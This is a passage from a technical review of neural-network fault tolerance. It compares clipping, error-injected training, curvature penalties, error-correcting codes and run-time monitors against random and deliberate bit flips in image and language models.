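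The flips also shift the weight slightly on average. The eight changes in the table add up to −0.21, so at an error rate of 1 percent the expected weight is 0.0979 instead of 0.10. In general, random flips shrink weights in this format by about twice the error rate.

The size of the error also depends on the range of the number format. Here a flip can change a weight by at most about the size of the largest weight, whereas a single flip in a 32-bit floating-point number can make a weight many orders of magnitude larger. In *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness Against Fault Injection Through Non-linear Weight Transformations*, Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024) flipped one bit in 100,000 in a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. Accuracy fell from 69.8 to 0.1 percent with 32-bit floating-point weights, but only from 66.9 to 48.0 percent with 8-bit weights.

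They then passed every stored weight through tanh, a curve that levels off at −1 and 1, and retrained the network briefly without injecting errors. After the same damage, the network kept 67.3 percent accuracy with 32-bit weights and 62.6 percent with 8-bit ones. With one bit in 10,000 flipped, it lost more than half its accuracy. Their 8-bit format covers −4 to 4, so a flipped top bit still changes the stored value by 4. Stutz and colleagues instead fit the range to each layer's weights, and their networks tolerate much higher error rates.

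### Training with flipped bits

Stutz and colleagues keep a precise floating-point copy of the weights throughout training. At each step, the software first clips every weight to a fixed range from −w_max to w_max. It rounds the weights to integers, converts them back to ordinary numbers w_q and computes the gradient on a batch of images. It then flips each stored bit with probability p, converts the damaged integers to weights w̃_q, and computes a second gradient on the same images. Both gradients update the precise copy:

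w_new = w − η·(g(w_q) + g(w̃_q))

For example, a precise weight of 0.103 rounds to 0.10, and a flipped bit might change the rounded value to 0.26. If the weight's gradient is 0.2 in the clean network and 0.4 in the damaged one, the software adds the two gradients, and a learning rate of 0.01 moves the precise weight from 0.103 to 0.097. The software then discards the flips and draws new ones at the next step.

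The clean gradient keeps accuracy from falling too far when the memory has no errors. Stutz and colleagues also wait until the loss falls below 1.75 before flipping bits, because errors from the start can prevent training from converging. The second gradient roughly doubles the computation during training, and training took about three times as long with their unoptimised code. Running the trained network takes no extra computation.

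### What each measure contributes

The main tests used a convolutional network with 5.5 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. At a bit error rate of 1 percent, about 440,000 of its stored bits are wrong. The table gives test error in percent, averaged over 50 random patterns of bit errors. Random guessing would give a test error of 90 percent.

| Network, 8-bit weights | No bit errors | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% |
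|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard number format | 4.36 | 24.76 | 72.65 | 87.40 |
| Improved number format | 4.32 | 11.28 | 32.05 | 68.65 |
| Improved format, weights clipped at 0.1 | 4.82 | 6.95 | 8.93 | 12.22 |
| The same, trained with 1% bit errors | 4.90 | 6.36 | 7.41 | 8.65 |

At a bit error rate of 1 percent, the better format lowers the test error by 40.6 points, clipping the weights lowers it by another 23.1, and injecting errors during training lowers it by only 1.5 more. These reductions depend on the order in which the measures are added, because their effects partly overlap. With a loose limit of 1 on the weights, injecting errors lowers the test error from 32.05 to 14.90 percent, but raises it from 4.32 to 7.38 percent when no bits flip. With a tighter limit of 0.05, the test error at the 1 percent rate is 7.18 percent even without injecting errors during training.

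Injecting errors during training helps more under harsher conditions. On MNIST, with 2 bits per weight and one bit in eight wrong, a network trained with injected errors had a test error of 0.9 percent, while one trained with clipping alone performed at chance level.

The improved format fits the range to the smallest and largest weight in each layer, stores unsigned instead of signed integers, and rounds to the nearest step instead of dropping the fraction. At a bit error rate of 0.5 percent, fitting the range while keeping signed integers raised the test error from 24.76 to 40.78 percent. Unsigned integers lowered it to 17.00 percent, and rounding to the nearest step lowered it to 11.28 percent. Without bit errors, none of these choices changed accuracy much.

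The format also helped when Stutz and colleagues applied it only after training, lowering the test error at a 1 percent bit error rate from 51.83 to 30.58 percent. Because training was already finished, the format could not affect how it distributed computation among neurons. A large part of the improvement in fault tolerance therefore requires no change in how much the network relies on single neurons.

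The tests also support the previous section's explanation that batch normalisation makes networks sensitive to weight errors because the errors make its stored statistics inaccurate. Stutz and colleagues mostly used group normalisation, which computes its statistics separately for each image. When they replaced it with batch normalisation, the test error at 0.5 percent bit errors rose from 11.28 to 52.52 percent. It fell to 9.63 percent when they computed the statistics from the test images instead of using the stored ones.

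### Does clipping spread the work?

Stutz and colleagues argue that clipping the weights adds redundancy to the network. The usual classification loss rewards high confidence, which requires the correct class to score much higher than the others. If no weight can be large, the network must combine more weights to produce this difference.

Spreading a sum over many small weights can reduce the effect of bit errors. Suppose that 100 weights, each with an input of 1, must add up to 1. One layer has a single weight of 1 and 99 weights of 0, while another has 100 weights of 0.01. Each layer's number format is scaled to its largest weight, so the range is 100 times wider in the first layer. With 8-bit weights and a bit error rate of 1 percent, the error in the sum has a standard deviation of about 1.16 in the first layer and 0.0116 in the second.

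The first layer does so badly because bit flips can also corrupt its zeros. Flipping the top bit of a stored zero turns it into about −1, whereas no flip in the second layer changes a weight by much more than 0.01. Spreading the sum over a hundred weights therefore reduces the typical error by a factor of 100. If weights were instead set to zero with probability 0.01, spreading the sum would reduce the error by a factor of only 10.

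However, all hundred weights may belong to the same neuron. The second layer would then tolerate bit errors very well but still lose its entire output if that neuron crashed.

Clipping helps because of how training arranges the weights within the allowed range, not just because smaller weights have smaller errors. Stutz and colleagues tested this with a network whose decisions don't change when all its weights shrink by the same factor. At 1 percent bit errors, its test error was 35.25 percent. Shrinking its weights to the range of a network clipped at 0.25 left the test error almost unchanged, at 35.28 percent, while the network trained with that limit had a test error of 16.09 percent.

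To test the role of high confidence, they used label smoothing, which sets a target of 0.9 instead of 1 for the correct class and divides the rest among the other nine classes. If their explanation is right, the network should need fewer weights and tolerate fewer errors with label smoothing. At 1 percent bit errors, label smoothing raised the test error from 13.08 to 29.40 percent for a limit of 0.15, from 8.93 to 10.59 percent for 0.1, and from 7.18 to 7.30 percent for 0.05.

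The effect is in the expected direction, but it almost disappears at the tightest of these limits, where the network tolerates errors best. Label smoothing also more directly makes the network's answer easier to overturn, because it reduces the correct class's lead, however many weights produce that lead. To match the smoothed targets, the correct class needs to score only about 4.4 (ln 81) higher than each of the others, whereas ordinary training keeps rewarding a larger lead.

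Stutz and colleagues also found that clipped networks had fewer weights at zero and more near the maximum. One of their measures of redundancy, the sum of all absolute weights divided by the largest, counts how many weights are large enough to matter. It would give 100 for the second layer above even if all its weights fed one neuron. Another measure, the share of neurons active in the final hidden layer, is more relevant to reliance on single neurons, and it rose after clipping. But each active neuron could still be indispensable, and Stutz and colleagues did not test this by removing neurons. A follow-up, *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021), repeats the redundancy argument and extends the training to bit flips chosen by an attacker.

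Without tight clipping, injected errors instead made the largest weights larger, mainly in the output layer. This fits the earlier analysis of additive noise, because the change a bit flip causes depends on which bit flips and on the range of the number format, and hardly at all on the weight's value. If these networks did come to rely less on single neurons, clipping is a more likely cause than the injected errors.

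### Other error rates and other chips

A network trained with random bit errors at one rate also tolerates lower rates, but its advantage disappears at higher ones. With weights clipped at 0.1, training with 1 percent bit errors lowered the test error at a bit error rate of 2 percent from 17.80 to 12.25 percent. At a rate of 2.5 percent it made almost no difference, with a test error of 27.21 percent compared with 27.02 percent for clipping alone. Training with 2 percent bit errors gave a test error of 10.91 percent at a rate of 2 percent, but raised the test error without bit errors from 4.90 to 5.71 percent.

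A network trained on one fixed pattern of bit errors can do much worse on other patterns, even those with fewer errors. Stutz and colleagues trained a network on a single pattern with 2.5 percent of bits wrong, and its test error on that pattern was 7.87 percent. When they removed some of these errors, leaving 1 percent of bits wrong, the test error rose to 14.14 percent. A chip with this network would therefore do worse at a higher voltage, which causes fewer bit errors. The other weights had probably adjusted to the permanent errors, so removing some of them disturbed the network again. Another network trained this way, with clipping at 0.15, had a test error of 7.41 percent on its own pattern and 61.59 percent on random patterns with 2.5 percent of bits wrong.

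They also used error patterns measured on three real chips. The figures below are again test errors in percent, and the last column is for networks trained with random errors at a rate of 1.5 percent.

| Chip and bit error rate | Improved format | Clipped at 0.05 | Clipped and trained with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip 1, about 2.7% | 89.84 | 10.50 | 9.37 |
| Chip 2, about 1% | 74.00 | 10.02 | 9.00 |
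| Chip 3, about 0.5% | 80.49 | 11.88 | 12.44 |

Clipping accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and on chip 3 injected errors made the result slightly worse. The arrangement of the errors can matter as much as their number. On chips 2 and 3, the errors line up in columns of the memory, so they can hit the top bit of many weights at once. When half a percent of bits flipped at random, the network in the table's last column had a test error of 6.50 percent, about half the figure for chip 3.

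### Erased weights and stuck feature maps

Earlier work on memory faults relied more on the hardware. Boukli Hacene and colleagues consider chips that detect which bits are faulty and replace them with the sign bit. If the sign bit is faulty, the chip sets the whole value to 0. In the 8-bit example, these replacements can lower the weight of 0.10 by at most 0.10, whereas an undetected flip can change it by 1.28.

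Because these errors always push values towards zero, Boukli Hacene and colleagues imitated them in training by setting random weights and neuron outputs to 0. Erasing values at twice the bit fault rate reproduced the damage well, while training with erasures at the fault rate brought no improvement. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet could run on 1.5 times less memory energy than a fault-free network of the same accuracy, and a ResNet trained with erasures could run on 2.3 times less.

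They insist on comparing networks of equal accuracy, because an engineer who accepts a small loss of accuracy could use a smaller network instead. In their tests, a fault-free network with about half the weights lost only 0.46 points of accuracy. Stutz and colleagues report a 20 percent energy saving for a loss of up to 1 point, but they measure it against a normally trained network, so a smaller network at full voltage might have saved more.

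Zahid, Gambardella and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, injected faults into the outputs of neurons. On the chips they studied, one faulty processing unit can hold an entire feature map at a single value. During training, they picked one layer at a time and held some of its feature maps at randomly chosen values. After training, they held each feature map in turn at every possible value and recorded the lowest accuracy, to directly test how much the network relied on any single unit.

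In a CIFAR-10 network with one-bit weights and outputs, the worst single fault lowered accuracy from 84.57 to 50.83 percent after ordinary training, but only from 85.07 to 81.26 percent after fault-aware training, in which 5 percent of feature maps were stuck. On ImageNet, both networks had accuracy near 54 percent before the fault, and the worst fault reduced it to 22.80 percent after ordinary training and 49.92 percent after fault-aware training. The usual hardware remedy is to build three copies of a critical feature map and take a vote. Keeping the worst-case error of a two-bit network below about 14 percent would require triplicating 278 feature maps after ordinary training but only two after fault-aware training.

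Dropping out whole feature maps worked about as well. It gave a better worst case than fault-aware training in four of five networks, even when the test fixed a map at the highest possible value instead of 0. This is surprising because silencing neurons should not prepare a network for neurons that fire permanently. Zahid and colleagues do not explain the result. The one-bit weights in most of these networks may have helped, since they prevent any feature map from having an unusually large outgoing weight.

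Dropout did less well when one position in the image was stuck in all feature maps at once. With this fault, the worst accuracy of a network with one-bit weights and two-bit outputs was 64.93 percent after ordinary training, 82.48 percent with dropout, and 86.55 percent after training with the same kind of fault. These results add to the earlier evidence that making units fail during training reduces reliance on single units.

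### Removing weights before the faults

If spare weights protect a network, removing them should make it more fragile. Dangarikar and Merkel (August 2026) tested this in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, using a small convolutional network for MNIST. They used adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify images altered slightly to fool it. They then pruned the network by zeroing up to 80 percent of its weights, smallest first, and retrained it. Finally, they fixed a growing share of the remaining weights at zero to simulate faults.

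| Weights pruned | Accuracy without faults | Accuracy with 40% faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.35 | 70.41 ± 31.10 |
| 20% | 98.35 | 80.89 ± 13.83 |
| 40% | 98.32 | 93.60 ± 1.36 |
| 60% | 98.39 | 89.10 ± 7.02 |
| 80% | 98.33 | 72.36 ± 16.96 |

The figures are percentages, and the second number is the standard deviation over five runs. Pruning did not consistently make the network more fragile. The best result came from removing 40 percent of the weights, but the spread between runs is too large to conclude that pruning helps. With 80 percent faults, every network performed close to chance.

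Dangarikar and Merkel count faults as a share of the surviving weights, so a 40 percent fault rate in the most heavily pruned network damages only 8 percent of the original weights. The comparison is fair if the chip stores only the surviving weights and each is equally likely to fail, but the pruned network then has a fifth as many faults as the unpruned one.

The result is only weak evidence against the idea that redundancy protects a network. Pruning removes the smallest weights, which may have contributed little, and retraining lets the network redistribute its computation across the remaining weights. A network that has lost 80 percent of its weights can also still have many more than MNIST requires.

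Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist altered images, made the unpruned network less tolerant of faults, with a clear gap once more than 20 percent of the weights were stuck. Dangarikar and Merkel injected no faults during training, so their experiment does not show whether pruning would undo any redundancy that clipping or training with bit errors creates.

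## Deliberate bit flips and training for a flat loss

Random bit errors rarely hit the few bits that matter most, but an attacker who can disturb memory will look for them. In some memory chips, an attacker can flip bits in one row of cells by heavily using a neighbouring row, an effect called Rowhammer. Training that directly penalises a sharp loss leaves an attacker fewer harmful bits to flip, but in the main experiments it made only about a sixth to a quarter of the fragile weights safe.

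### Average damage and worst damage

*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack on a ResNet-18 with 93 million stored bits. Thirteen chosen flips cut its accuracy from 69.8 to 0.1 percent, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. A network that Stutz and colleagues trained with random bit errors lost only 2.5 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 when about 440,000 of its bits were wrong. The networks and tasks differ, but much of the gap comes from the choice of bits. If 100 of the 93 million bits would each ruin the network, thirteen random flips would hit at least one of them about once in 70,000 tries, while an attacker who can find them needs only one flip. Average accuracy under random errors is therefore the wrong measure of safety against an attacker.

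The trace of the Hessian, which weight noise penalises, is also an average measure. It equals the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. For a small change of total length r to d weights, and ignoring the slope of the loss, the rise in loss is

average over random directions = (r²/2)·Tr(H)/d

worst direction = (r²/2)·λ_max

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. If a network has 1,000 weights, one eigenvalue of 100 and 999 eigenvalues of 0.1, the trace is about 200. The worst direction then raises the loss 500 times as much as a random one does. Training could halve the trace by removing all the small eigenvalues, and the worst direction would be as bad as before.

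### Penalising the largest curvatures

*Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (Pranto, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty α·Tr₅₀ to the loss, where Tr₅₀ is the sum of the Hessian's 50 largest eigenvalues and α sets the penalty's strength.

A large network has too many second derivatives to compute them all, so Pranto and colleagues estimate the trace with random vectors. Each entry of a vector v is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the average of vᵀHv equals the trace. For two weights with curvatures 3 and 2 and a mixed derivative of 1, v = (1, 1) gives 3 + 2 + 2·1 = 7 and v = (1, −1) gives 3 + 2 − 2·1 = 3. Their average is the trace, 5. The software can compute vᵀHv by differentiating the loss twice, without storing H. Pranto and colleagues include the trace in the loss, whereas weight noise penalises it indirectly, through random disturbances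 during training.

It is unclear how well the method singles out the largest eigenvalues. The published algorithm averages vᵀHv over random vectors v, which estimates the trace of H, the sum of all its eigenvalues. Finding the largest ones requires further steps that turn each vector towards the directions of highest curvature, and the algorithm does not include them. If the software followed the algorithm exactly, it penalised the trace, as weight noise does.

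To keep training stable, the software adds the penalty only when the curvature on the current batch exceeds a level based on earlier batches. Training a ResNet18 with this method took 342 seconds per pass through CIFAR-10, compared with 36 seconds for ordinary training. For ImageNet, Pranto and colleagues started from trained networks and computed the penalty only for the last layer, which lengthened each pass for a ResNet50 by 19 percent.

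### Fewer fragile weights

Pranto and colleagues count a weight as fragile if flipping one of its bits lowers accuracy by more than 10 percent of its original value. For a network with 98.7 percent accuracy, this means a drop to below 88.9 percent. They tested all 32 bits of every weight in the two MNIST networks. Doing the same for the ResNet18 would have taken 503 days, so they tested only the exponent bits there. On ImageNet they tested only the top exponent bit, and only half of the convolutional weights in the ResNet50. The results, in percent, were:

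| Network and task | Fragile, ordinary | Fragile, penalised | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 48.3 | 38.8 | 98.73 | 98.66 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 46.6 | 34.6 | 99.61 | 98.91 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 40.1 | 33.6 | 92.43 | 93.68 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 43.4 | 36.6 | 76.13 | 75.09 |
| DeiT-Tiny, ImageNet | 43.7 | 36.8 | 72.19 | 71.93 |

The number of bits whose flip destroys at least 90 percent of the accuracy fell by 20 to 50 percent. For the ResNet50, the published counts of fragile weights instead imply similar drops of about 38 and 32 percent. DeiT-Tiny is a small transformer for images.

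These reductions make a random flip less likely to do serious harm, but they help much less against an attacker who can choose which bit to flip. Such an attacker needs only one fragile weight, and the penalised ResNet18 still had 3.7 million, down from 4.4 million.

The penalty looks more useful in a test with several chosen flips. It raised the number of flips needed to reduce ImageNet accuracy to 0.1 percent from 13 to 31 for a ResNet18 and from 11 to 29 for a ResNet50. Pranto and colleagues cite evidence that practical attacks on protected memory typically flip fewer than 10 to 20 bits, so such an increase could prevent them from causing complete failure, though partial failure would take fewer flips. They took the test's settings from the study that introduced the attack, which used low-precision weights. That explains why the ordinary networks survived several flips, although a single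 flip can ruin a network with 32-bit floating-point weights.

### Why flattening might help against huge errors

A flat loss is less directly linked to these results than it seems. In the two MNIST networks, more than 90 percent of the harmful flips hit the top exponent bit, which can turn a weight of 0.1 into about 10³⁷. The curvature of the loss describes the effect of small weight changes and cannot predict the effect of a change this large.

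In a network with ReLU, the sign of the weight matters more. When the input is positive, the flip makes the neuron's output enormous if the weight is positive, but if the weight is negative, the neuron's sum becomes hugely negative and ReLU sets the output to 0, which is no worse than a crash of the neuron. This would explain why slightly less than half of the weights were fragile in every ordinary network. Training could therefore make fewer weights fragile by making fewer of them positive, whatever happened to the curvature.

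Another possible explanation is that the curvature penalty silenced some neurons. With a squared error, the curvature along an outgoing weight is proportional to the square of the neuron's output, so the penalty favours small outputs. If a bit flip changes the weight to 10³⁷, an output of 0.001 gives no protection because the product is still enormous, but an output of exactly 0 makes the corrupted weight harmless. If so, the network would have tolerated more faults while using fewer neurons, rather than by spreading its work across more of them.

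Another result is consistent with this explanation. When Pranto and colleagues removed the 70 percent of weights that mattered least, the penalised ResNet18 kept its accuracy, while the ordinary one lost nearly all of it. A network that uses fewer weights would behave this way, but so might one with a flatter loss. They did not count silent neurons or remove neurons one at a time, so the experiments don't show which is the cause.

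The optimiser could also account for part of the improvement. Pranto and colleagues trained the ordinary MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with stochastic gradient descent and the penalised ones with RMSProp, which gives each weight its own step size, as Adam does. They report no network trained with RMSProp but without the penalty. That comparison would have been informative because Bellarmino and colleagues had found that changing the optimiser could affect fault masking far more than their gradient penalty did. On ImageNet, the ordinary ResNet50 appears to be the downloaded network with no further training, so the penalised network's extra training could also have contributed to the improvement.

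### Other ways to flatten the loss

Pranto and colleagues compared their penalty with weight decay and three other methods. Sharpness-aware minimisation computes each gradient at nearby weights where the loss is higher. AdaHessian uses curvature to choose the step size for each weight, which does not necessarily flatten the loss. HERO trains networks to withstand small, bounded changes such as rounding.

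One test measured the Hessian trace of trained networks, and the other counted fragile weights in the small MNIST network. Only AdaHessian and sharpness-aware minimisation appear in both. The values after ± are standard deviations.

| Training method | Trace, MNIST | Trace, CIFAR-10 | Fragile weights, MNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 124 ± 64 | 3,809 ± 803 | 48.3 |
| Weight decay | 128 ± 52 | 4,117 ± 1,032 | – |
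| AdaHessian | 127 ± 71 | 3,718 ± 932 | 47.7 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 134 ± 75 | 3,677 ± 900 | 48.6 |
| HERO | – | – | 47.0 |
| Hessian penalty | 87 ± 39 | 2,730 ± 763 | 38.8 |

None of the existing methods changed either measure much. Pranto and colleagues write that all of them reduced the number of fragile weights, but with sharpness-aware minimisation the count rose slightly, from 10,544 to 10,621.

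The trace measurements vary too much to support a firm ranking. If each standard deviation comes from five trained networks, the Hessian penalty's advantage over ordinary training is only about 1.1 standard errors on MNIST and 2.2 on CIFAR-10. The count of fragile weights is more convincing because it covers every bit, but it appears to come from one network per method.

Sharpness-aware minimisation may also have been run with poor settings. The method is meant to improve accuracy on new data, but its MNIST network was only 97.15 percent accurate, compared with 98.73 percent for ordinary training. The result shows only that this version did not protect the small network.

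### Shrinking the most sensitive weights

In October 2026, Rahaman and Bhunia (2026), in *LEAN*, proposed a penalty that takes account of how the chip stores each weight. They use 8-bit integers scaled to the largest weight in each layer. Flipping the top bit then changes any weight in the layer by the same amount Δ, slightly more than the size of the largest weight. To first order, the damage from such a flip is

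d_i = |∂L/∂w_i|·Δ

so training can reduce it by lowering the gradient or by narrowing the range. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the most sensitive 1 percent of weights accounted for 19.5 percent of the total damage by this measure.

Their method, LEAN, penalises both factors. One term is the average of d_i over the most sensitive 1 percent of weights. The other discourages weights beyond the 99th percentile of their layer. Suppose a layer's largest weight is 1.27 but 99 percent of its weights are no larger than 0.40. Reducing the outliers to 0.40 shrinks Δ from 1.28 to 0.40, so flipping the top bit of any weight in the layer changes that weight by about a third as much.

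Rahaman and Bhunia trained nine image networks with this penalty for ten more passes through the data. The number of weights above the threshold that originally marked the top 1 percent fell by a factor of 5 to 13, and accuracy fell by at most 0.5 points. They then flipped real bits in the ResNet-18 to check that the damage had fallen too. The 100 worst flips they found raised the loss by an average of 0.009, down from 0.031 before the extra training.

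Most of this improvement came from narrowing the range, which alone reduced the rise in loss to 0.012. Penalising only the gradients of the most sensitive weights left the rise at 0.030. Making this penalty ten times stronger cut the measured number of sensitive weights by almost two thirds, but the worst flips did as much damage as before. A penalty on all the gradients, like the one Bellarmino and colleagues tested, lowered the rise only to 0.026.

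This agrees with Stutz and colleagues' finding that the number format and weight range matter more than injecting bit errors during training. The result gives little reason to think that the network spread its computation more evenly. The most sensitive weights' share of the total gradient hardly changed, and four fifths of the weights still above the threshold were in the first few layers, which every image passes through. Rahaman and Bhunia did not measure the effect of removing neurons.

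They also retested Hessian-aware training and got less favourable results than Pranto and colleagues had reported. The table gives the ResNet-18's accuracy in percent after chosen bit flips. In the last two columns, an error-correcting code protects the most sensitive 1 percent of weights. WCAT is an earlier method that learns the range of the number format during training.

| Training method | 10 flips, no code | 25 flips, no code | 200 flips, with code | 500 flips, with code |
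|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41 | 11 | 26 | 10 |
| Hessian penalty | 44 | 11 | 31 | 14 |
| WCAT | 80 | 48 | 95 | 75 |
| LEAN | 81 | 36 | 95 | 94 |

Without the code, every network in the table had close to chance accuracy after 100 flips. The LEAN network with the code kept 94 percent accuracy after 500 flips in two of three training runs, but fell to chance in the third.

The retest is only a partial replication, because Rahaman and Bhunia gave all the methods the same ten-pass schedule instead of each method's original settings, and most entries come from one training run. An ordinary ResNet-18 from a separate run had 86 percent accuracy after ten unprotected flips, compared with 41 percent for the one in the table. Differences between runs can therefore be as large as those between methods.

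LEAN's protection against attacks meant to make a network mistake one particular class for another varied greatly between networks. With the code in place, such attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 succeeded 93 percent of the time after ordinary training and 4 percent after LEAN. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, they succeeded 97 percent of the time after ordinary training and 96 percent after LEAN. The penalty measures damage across all classes together, so a weight that matters mainly to one class in a thousand can have little effect on it. When Zhou and colleagues removed single units, they similarly found severe damage to individual classes that did not show in average accuracy.

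### Correcting or detecting the flips

An error-correcting code stores extra check bits that let the chip work out which bits have changed. Unlike training, it restores the exact original weights, so it works however the network divides its work. A code that covers every weight takes up 12 to 20 percent of the memory, according to Rahaman and Bhunia, and protecting only the sensitive weights takes less. Training and correction can also be combined. For one fixed level of protection, their ordinary ResNet-18 needed 18.0 percent of its weight bits for checks, and the LEAN version needed 4.8 percent.

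The usual objection to error correction is that an attacker can concentrate flips in one block of memory until there are too many to correct. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) uses a secret key to decide which weights share a block. It hides the check bits in the low-order bits of less sensitive weights, so the code needs no extra memory. In one test, on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the code could correct four errors per block. When neighbouring weights shared blocks, 500 chosen flips gave 22 blocks more than four errors each, and accuracy fell to 10.1 percent. With the secret arrangement, the same flips put at most three errors in any block, and accuracy was 94.9 percent.

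The code cannot repair weights that it doesn't cover. In an ImageNet ResNet-18 with 10 percent of the weights protected, it corrected every protected block, but flips in the unprotected weights still reduced accuracy to 1.5 percent. The storage scheme can protect at most about 48 percent of a network because the check bits must fit in the other weights.

A stronger code, which corrects 12 errors per block, also handles random errors well. At a bit error rate of 12 percent, a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 93.1 percent, compared with 95.1 percent without errors. That test assumed no errors in the layers holding the check bits. When errors could occur there too, accuracy was 89.3 percent.

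Run-time checks look for signs of damage while the network is working. In *BARE-AI*, Rahaman and colleagues describe a monitor that records statistics of each layer's outputs, such as the share of zeros, and compares them with values from the undamaged network. They report detection accuracy of up to 98 percent on image networks, with less than 4 percent more chip area and about 10 percent more delay. This overhead does not grow with the number of flips, whereas an error-correcting code needs more check bits to correct more errors.

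After an alarm, the monitor replaces outlying weights with the layer's average, which does not recover their original values. The monitor can also miss a changed weight if its new value is still within the layer's usual range. For example, if a layer's weights average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, flipping the top bit in the 8-bit format from the previous section turns 0.10 into −1.18, almost six standard deviations from the average. The same flip turns 0.90 into −0.38, which is less than two standard deviations away.

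Pranto and colleagues combined their training with an existing defence that adds decoy neurons where attacks are likely. With 150 decoys in an ImageNet ResNet50, an attacker needed 17 bit flips to lower accuracy by more than 10 percent after ordinary training, and 31 after Hessian-aware training. With 30 decoys, the Hessian-aware network withstood about as many flips as the ordinary network did with 150, and ran in less than half the time.

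### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that stops a standard attack may still fail against an attacker who knows how it works, and Pranto and colleagues report no attack designed against their training method. Their search for several harmful flips had full access to the trained network but used gradients to find candidates. A penalty that changes the gradients could make harmful bits harder to find without making them harmless, as happened when Rahaman and Bhunia penalised only the gradients of the most sensitive weights. Part of the increase from 13 to 31 flips might therefore reflect a less effective search. This problem does not affect the counts of fragile weights, because Pranto and colleagues flipped the bits directly.

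The attacker in the LEAN tests knew the weights, the gradients and which weights the code protected, but chose the most damaging flip at each step without planning several flips ahead. Rahaman and Bhunia assumed that the code would correct every flip in a protected bit, and did not simulate it. This assumption holds only if the chip repairs errors before the attacker can build up too many in one block.

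*SANAI* tested that possibility on a small language model. An attacker who knew how the blocks were arranged needed about 600 errors to do as much damage as 26 flips did to the unprotected model. When the key was secret, the code repaired the model after as many as 1,300 errors. An attacker who had the key could overload blocks again, but Rahaman and colleagues found that the same number of errors did less damage than when each block held neighbouring weights.

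Rahaman and colleagues tested the run-time monitor against attackers who knew which statistics it recorded and chose flips and inputs to keep those statistics normal. They report at least 93.8 percent detection accuracy, measured with software that imitated the monitor, not in an attack on a finished chip. Habibur Rahaman and Swarup Bhunia co-wrote all three of these 2026 papers, so the tests against informed attackers are not independent of one another.

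## Large language models and single points of failure

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Even small models have tens of millions of weights and large ones have billions, and losing almost any single weight is unimportant. But some language models depend so heavily on a few internal values that one flipped bit can ruin them.

### One bit among 200,000

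Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, injected random faults into OPT-125M, a small language model with 125 million weights, most of which they stored as 8-bit integers. In each trial, they flipped each bit of these integers with probability 0.0003, so about 200,000 bits flipped. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. A perplexity of 25 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens.

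The undamaged model had a perplexity of 25. Perplexity stayed close to that in most of the 500 trials, but it exceeded 100 in 26 of them and reached 6,442 in the worst. Liu and Chen took some of the collapsed models, narrowed down the faults responsible and replayed them one at a time. In some cases a single flipped bit was enough to cause the collapse. Flipping the top bit of one weight raised the perplexity of an otherwise intact OPT-125M to about 2,480. Single flips also raised the perplexity of Llama-2-7B from 5.2 to 21,800 and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 6.1 to 428,000.

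Bits that can each make a model collapse must be rare. If every collapse of OPT-125M came from a single bit, about 180 such bits among some 680 million would explain its failure rate. Adding weights does not reliably remove them: in 1,000 trials per model at the same error rate, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed 34 times, while Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has less than a tenth as many weights, collapsed twice.

At much higher error rates, size helped only after an error-correcting code had repaired most of the errors. Rahaman and colleagues tested their code on language models at error rates of up to 8 percent, and the unprotected models collapsed at every rate above zero. At 8 percent, three protected models with 7 to 13 billion weights performed as well as undamaged ones, while the two smallest became much worse.

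### How a large activation magnifies an error

The faults that Liu and Chen traced in OPT-125M all affected weights attached to input channel 706 in one layer. A channel is one entry in the list of numbers that a layer receives. Channel 706 reached a value of about 6, while the channels around it mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2.

A layer multiplies each input x by a weight, so an error of Δ in the weight changes the output by x·Δ. If a flipped bit changes a weight by 0.5, the output changes by 3 on channel 706 but by at most 0.1 on an ordinary channel. A flip on channel 706 therefore adds as much average squared error as 900 independent flips on ordinary channels.

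Before a fault, a weight close to zero contributes little, even on channel 706. If its top bit flips, the weight becomes large and the channel magnifies the error. The opposite probably happened in the LeNet that Bellarmino and colleagues tested, where silent neurons made even enormous weights harmless.

### Spreading one value over many channels

Liu and Chen's remedy requires no training. It rotates the inputs of a layer so that a large value on one channel becomes many smaller values, and rotates the weights to match. For two channels, the rotation replaces the values (a, b) with

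((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2)

so (6, 0) becomes (4.24, 4.24). Suppose that the two weights are 0.5 and 0.1, which gives an output of 6 × 0.5 = 3. The same rotation turns the weights into 0.424 and 0.283, and the output is 4.24 × 0.424 + 4.24 × 0.283, which is again 3. For a whole layer with inputs X and weights W, the rule is

X·W = (X·Q)·(Qᵀ·W)

where Q is any matrix that satisfies Q·Qᵀ = I, with I the identity matrix. Apart from rounding, the layer computes exactly what it did before.

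Each further round of pairing doubles the number of channels that share the value and divides its size by √2. After nine rounds, the 6 on channel 706 has become 512 values of about 0.27, not much larger than the ordinary ones. Mixing every channel this thoroughly would take time, so Liu and Chen run sample texts through the model to find the largest channels, then mix those fully and the others less. They rotate the weights once, before storing them, but the model has to rotate the inputs every time it runs.

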